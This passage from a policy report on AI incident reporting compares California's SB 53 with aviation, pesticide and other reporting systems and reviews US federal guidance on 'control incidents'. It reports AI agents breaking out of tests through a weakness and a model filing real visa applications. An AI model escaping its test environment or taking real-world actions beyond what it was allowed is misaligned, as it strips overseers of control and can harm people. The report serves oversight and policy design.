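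An independent investigator with legal powers could also have examined why staff let the tests continue, a question METR had agreed not to investigate. The last recommendation resembles NHTSA's checks after a recall on whether the remedy worked. The requirements of most AI reporting laws end once the authority has the report.

The brief deals with models that misbehave, and its proposals would do little for people harmed by a working product. Requiring vendors of hiring software to keep data would help only if someone then compared the results for different groups.

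### Lessons from nine other industries

Wei and Heim took a broader approach. They studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then described any reporting system by seven choices its designers have to make. The choices show how little SB 53 has in common with NASA's system for pilots:

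| Choice | NASA's system for pilots | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both, with fines for failing to report |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots and other aviation workers, to NASA | Developers (and, if they wish, the public), to the state |
| Type of incident: safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety, and theft of models |
| How far the danger has developed, from hazard to actual harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
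| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Only NASA's staff | The state |
| What happens afterwards | Safety alerts and anonymised public reports | A summary for the governor and legislature |

Wei and Heim argue that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, so a country may need separate systems for the two purposes. The EU's AI Office both receives reports and enforces the Act. A similar combination of roles made pilots distrust the FAA's own reporting scheme.

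They also recommend collecting reports from many groups of people. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. One study they cite estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had also submitted. Pesticides may be a closer parallel to AI, because the harm can reach farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crop. Poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies contribute data. An AI equivalent might include schools, hospitals, police and companies that resell models, some of which would hear of harms before the developer did.

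### Overload, secrecy and blame

Broader duties would bring in more reports than an agency could read. Suppose a narrow rule produces 20 reports a year, 10 of them important, and a broad rule produces 5,000, 100 of them important. If the staff have time to read 1,000 and pick them at random, they will find about 20 of the 100 important ones, twice as many as under the narrow rule. They could do better by sorting the reports first, as NASA does with more than 10,000 a month.

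The burden on companies is harder to dismiss, because writing reports during an emergency takes staff away from dealing with it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, followed by a full report once the company has the problem under control. Less urgent events could go into regular summaries. They would keep the broad duties light and save demanding disclosures for the worst cases.

There are also good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker, and companies want to protect trade secrets. When California's Office of Emergency Services reports to the governor and legislature, it must leave out anything that would compromise security or trade secrets, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by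 default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Some state laws go further and limit officials' sharing of such assessments. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the federal government is better placed to act on a national security risk but might never see the assessments. They point out that the EU can share incident information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Other developers don't need the full account. A short notice that agents had left a test through a particular weakness would have been enough for Anthropic to know what to look for in its old records, without publishing OpenAI's secrets.

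The fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes may be the biggest obstacle to candid reports. The Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to disclose only what its own risk assessments find, it can avoid disclosure by making weaker assessments. They would set minimum requirements for the assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

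GovAI's safe harbours are meant to reduce the fear of punishment. They would do the public little harm if they only protected companies from fines for near misses. But if they also protected companies from lawsuits over deaths, families like the Raines would lose the means they used to get their evidence in front of OpenAI's managers.

### The American federal process

No federal law in the United States clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed real visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies had a national security obligation to disclose such incidents and remedy the harm, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

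Days later, Hoefer reports, the task force asked Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, to design a way for companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and other incidents. The day after that, the standards institute NIST, the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency published the voluntary guidance on control incidents.

The guidance is much broader than the state laws. It defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and it sets up channels for reporting both near misses and control incidents to the three agencies. It excludes cases where an attacker's hidden instructions are the main cause of an agent's behaviour, because the agent has then not crossed the boundary by itself. Companies should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and write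 a report afterwards. OpenAI's warnings in May and June would probably have been at least near misses under these definitions, but the guidance is voluntary.

SB 53 lets California accept federal rules in place of its own if the federal reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter. The October guidance covers more kinds of event, but it is voluntary, so it is unclear whether it could qualify. Michael's process might qualify if it becomes binding.

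In November, the task force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Under such a limit, people harmed by a company's models could still sue it and ask a court for the report.
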